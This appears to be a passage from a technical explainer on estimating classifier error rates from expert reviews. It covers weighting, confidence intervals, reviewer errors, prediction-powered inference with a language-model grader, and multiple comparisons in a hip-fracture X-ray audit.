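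Dividing 66 by 400 would give 16.5%, which is far too high because mismatches make up a quarter of the sample but only a twentieth of the cases. Collections made up largely of mismatches need the same caution. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) deliberately chose many texts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disagreed with the original labels, had people relabel them, and then tested several models, including Claude, on the resulting dataset. The paper warns readers to keep this selection in mind when reading Claude's scores.

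The uncertainty of the estimate comes from both groups:

variance = (share of cases)² × p × (1 − p) / (number reviewed), added over the groups

Here p is the share of a group's reviewed cases that the classifier got wrong. The mismatches contribute 0.05² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 = 0.000006 and the matches 0.95² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 300 = 0.000059. The square root of the total is 0.0081, so the 95% interval is 4.9% plus or minus 1.6 points, or roughly 3.3% to 6.5%.

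About 90% of the variance comes from the matches, because each wrong match in the sample represents about 32 in the whole group, while each confirmed mismatch represents only five. Reading the remaining 400 mismatches would narrow the interval only slightly, to about 3.4% to 6.4%. Reading 400 more matches instead would narrow it to about 3.8% to 6.0%, if 2% of those were wrong too. Experts who want a more precise estimate of the error rate should therefore spend their time on matches, even though mismatches are the better place to look for failure modes.

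The interval is also rough because the experts found so few wrong matches. An exact calculation for 6 out of 300 gives a range of 0.7% to 4.3%. Even if the experts had found none, up to about 1% of the group, or 95 matches, might still be wrong.

*TamilEOT* (2026) applies the same weighting to its own labels. The paper presents a collection of Tamil telephone speech for training software to recognise when a speaker has finished. A listener's check put label accuracy at 99.3% for the 62.3% of test clips on which two sources of labels agreed, and at 93.5% for the rest. The weighted average is 97.1%, so a model that scored much higher would be reproducing mistakes in the labels. The estimate is based on one listener and 197 clips, and three of the listener's verdicts were wrong.

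Errors by the reviewers matter most when real errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) studies this for online content, with a language model as the labeller. Its formula works equally well for experts who review matches:

observed rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the share of errors that the reviewers recognise, and f is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly call errors. If r is 0.90 and f is 0.01, an observed error rate of 2% among the matches implies a true rate of 1.1%. Reviewers who wrongly flag one correct decision in a hundred would therefore nearly double the apparent number of shared errors.

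A second expert needs to recheck some of the 294 matches that the first expert accepted, as well as the six judged wrong. Rechecking only those six would be another selective review, this time of the first expert. According to the content study, r and f should come from a sample drawn and weighted the same way as the main one, because labellers may make more mistakes on the kinds of item that carry the most weight.

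Ambiguous cases add a different kind of uncertainty. When a diagnostic test sometimes gives an unclear result, the FDA suggests, as one option, reporting two sets of figures, one counting the unclear results as positive and the other counting them as negative. Reviewers can do the same with cases they can't settle. Suppose that, besides the confirmed errors, the experts could not decide on 15 of the mismatches and 9 of the matches. The error rate is 4.9% if none of these are errors and 8.5% if all of them are, and further review of the same material would not close that gap.

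### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

A language model can grade thousands of decisions for the price of a few expert reviews, but its error count will be biased if the model is too strict or too lenient. Prediction-powered inference can use such grades without assuming they are accurate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for many kinds of scientific measurement, from proteins to galaxies, and proved that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

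Suppose a language model grades 10,000 of a classifier's decisions and calls 6% of them wrong. Experts grade a separate random sample of 400 and find 20 errors. The language model grades the same 400 and reports 24, so it overstates the error rate by 4/400, or one percentage point. The corrected estimate is 6% − 1% = 5%. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) writes the method as a sum of these two parts:

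estimate = average automatic grade on the large set + average of (expert grade − automatic grade) on the small set

Each grade is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The estimate adds the automatic grades once and subtracts them once, so their bias cancels on average. This works only if both sets are random samples of the same population and nobody has tuned the language model on the experts' sample. It would fail if the experts had graded only mismatches.

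The gain depends on how often the language model and the experts agree on each decision. Suppose they disagree on 6 of the 400 decisions in the example, where the model raises 5 false alarms and misses 1 error. The table compares this with a poor grader that raises 30 false alarms and misses 10 errors.

| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| 400 expert grades alone | ±2.1 points |
| With the good grader | ±1.3 points |
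| With the poor grader | ±3.1 points |
| With the poor grader, given a weight of about 0.2 | ±2.0 points |

The experts would have to grade about 1,100 decisions to reach ±1.3 points on their own. The poor grader makes the estimate less precise than using no grader, because the correction becomes noisy. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by multiplying the automatic grades by a weight, λ, chosen from the data. When λ is 0, only the experts' grades count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the weighted formula and notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that, with a suitable λ, its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the experts' grades alone.

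*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) adds a further refinement by choosing which cases the experts see. A case is more likely to go to an expert if the automatic predictions leave more uncertainty about it. Weights then correct for the uneven selection, and the intervals remain valid in large samples. As with any of these methods, the interval is for the error rate the experts would find if they read every case, so it doesn't cover the experts' own mistakes.

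### When the group has only six cases

An overall error rate is weak evidence about a small group. In the hip-fracture audit, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the classifier got three of six X-rays of abnormal bones wrong. An exact 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 12% to 88%, so the classifier might fail on anywhere from one in eight such patients to nearly all of them.

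The team can still test whether the classifier does worse on this group than on the rest. If its ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 X-rays, a given group of six would have had about a 2 in 10,000 chance of containing three or more of them. That would be strong evidence if the team had named the group in advance, but the radiologist thought of it after reading the errors.

This is called the multiple comparisons problem. A 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable when testing one group, but someone who tests 20 unrelated groups, none of which is really different, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that multiplies each p-value by the number of groups tested. With this correction, the result for abnormal bones would still meet the usual 5% standard if the radiologist had considered no more than about 230 groups.

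Nobody can say how many groups the radiologist could have noticed. The radiologist didn't work through a list, but would presumably have noticed if three of the errors had involved a rotated pelvis, an old injury or a badly exposed image. If ten yes-or-no characteristics defined 1,024 groups of six, at least one group would contain three or more errors by chance about 20% of the time, though this is only a rough guide because it treats the groups as unrelated. The team also combined Paget's disease with severe deformities of the top of the thigh bone, and a slightly wider or narrower definition of the group might have given a different error rate.

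However, the correction treats a high error rate as equally plausible in every group, and it isn't. Abnormal bone changes the pattern that the classifier uses, so a radiologist has more reason to expect errors there than in X-rays taken on a Tuesday. After noticing the pattern of errors, the team also searched all 400 X-rays for abnormal bones, so its count included the three that the classifier got right.

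The consequences of the two possible mistakes support the auditors' defence that they were looking for failures, not measuring them. A false suspicion takes time to check, whereas dismissing a real failure for lack of statistical significance could leave patients with untreated fractures. Raising suspicions on limited evidence therefore makes sense, provided that nobody quotes the 50% as the classifier's error rate on abnormal bones.

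Fresh cases can show whether the weakness is real because the group is already defined and only one comparison is needed. Suppose the hospital collects 30 more X-rays of such hips. If the classifier's true error rate on them were the ordinary 2.5%, it would make four or more errors less than 1% of the time. Six errors would therefore confirm the weakness, but the estimated error rate of 20% would have an interval of about 8% to 39%. Estimating a rate near 20% to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 cases.

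The team might not have had to wait for new patients. It had drawn the 400 X-rays at random from a set of 4,577, all from the same emergency department and with known outcomes. If abnormal bones were equally common in the rest, there would be about 60 more. Someone would have to find them without looking at the classifier's output, perhaps by searching the written reports for "Paget". As with the scaphoid fractures, the new estimate should leave out the original six X-rays.
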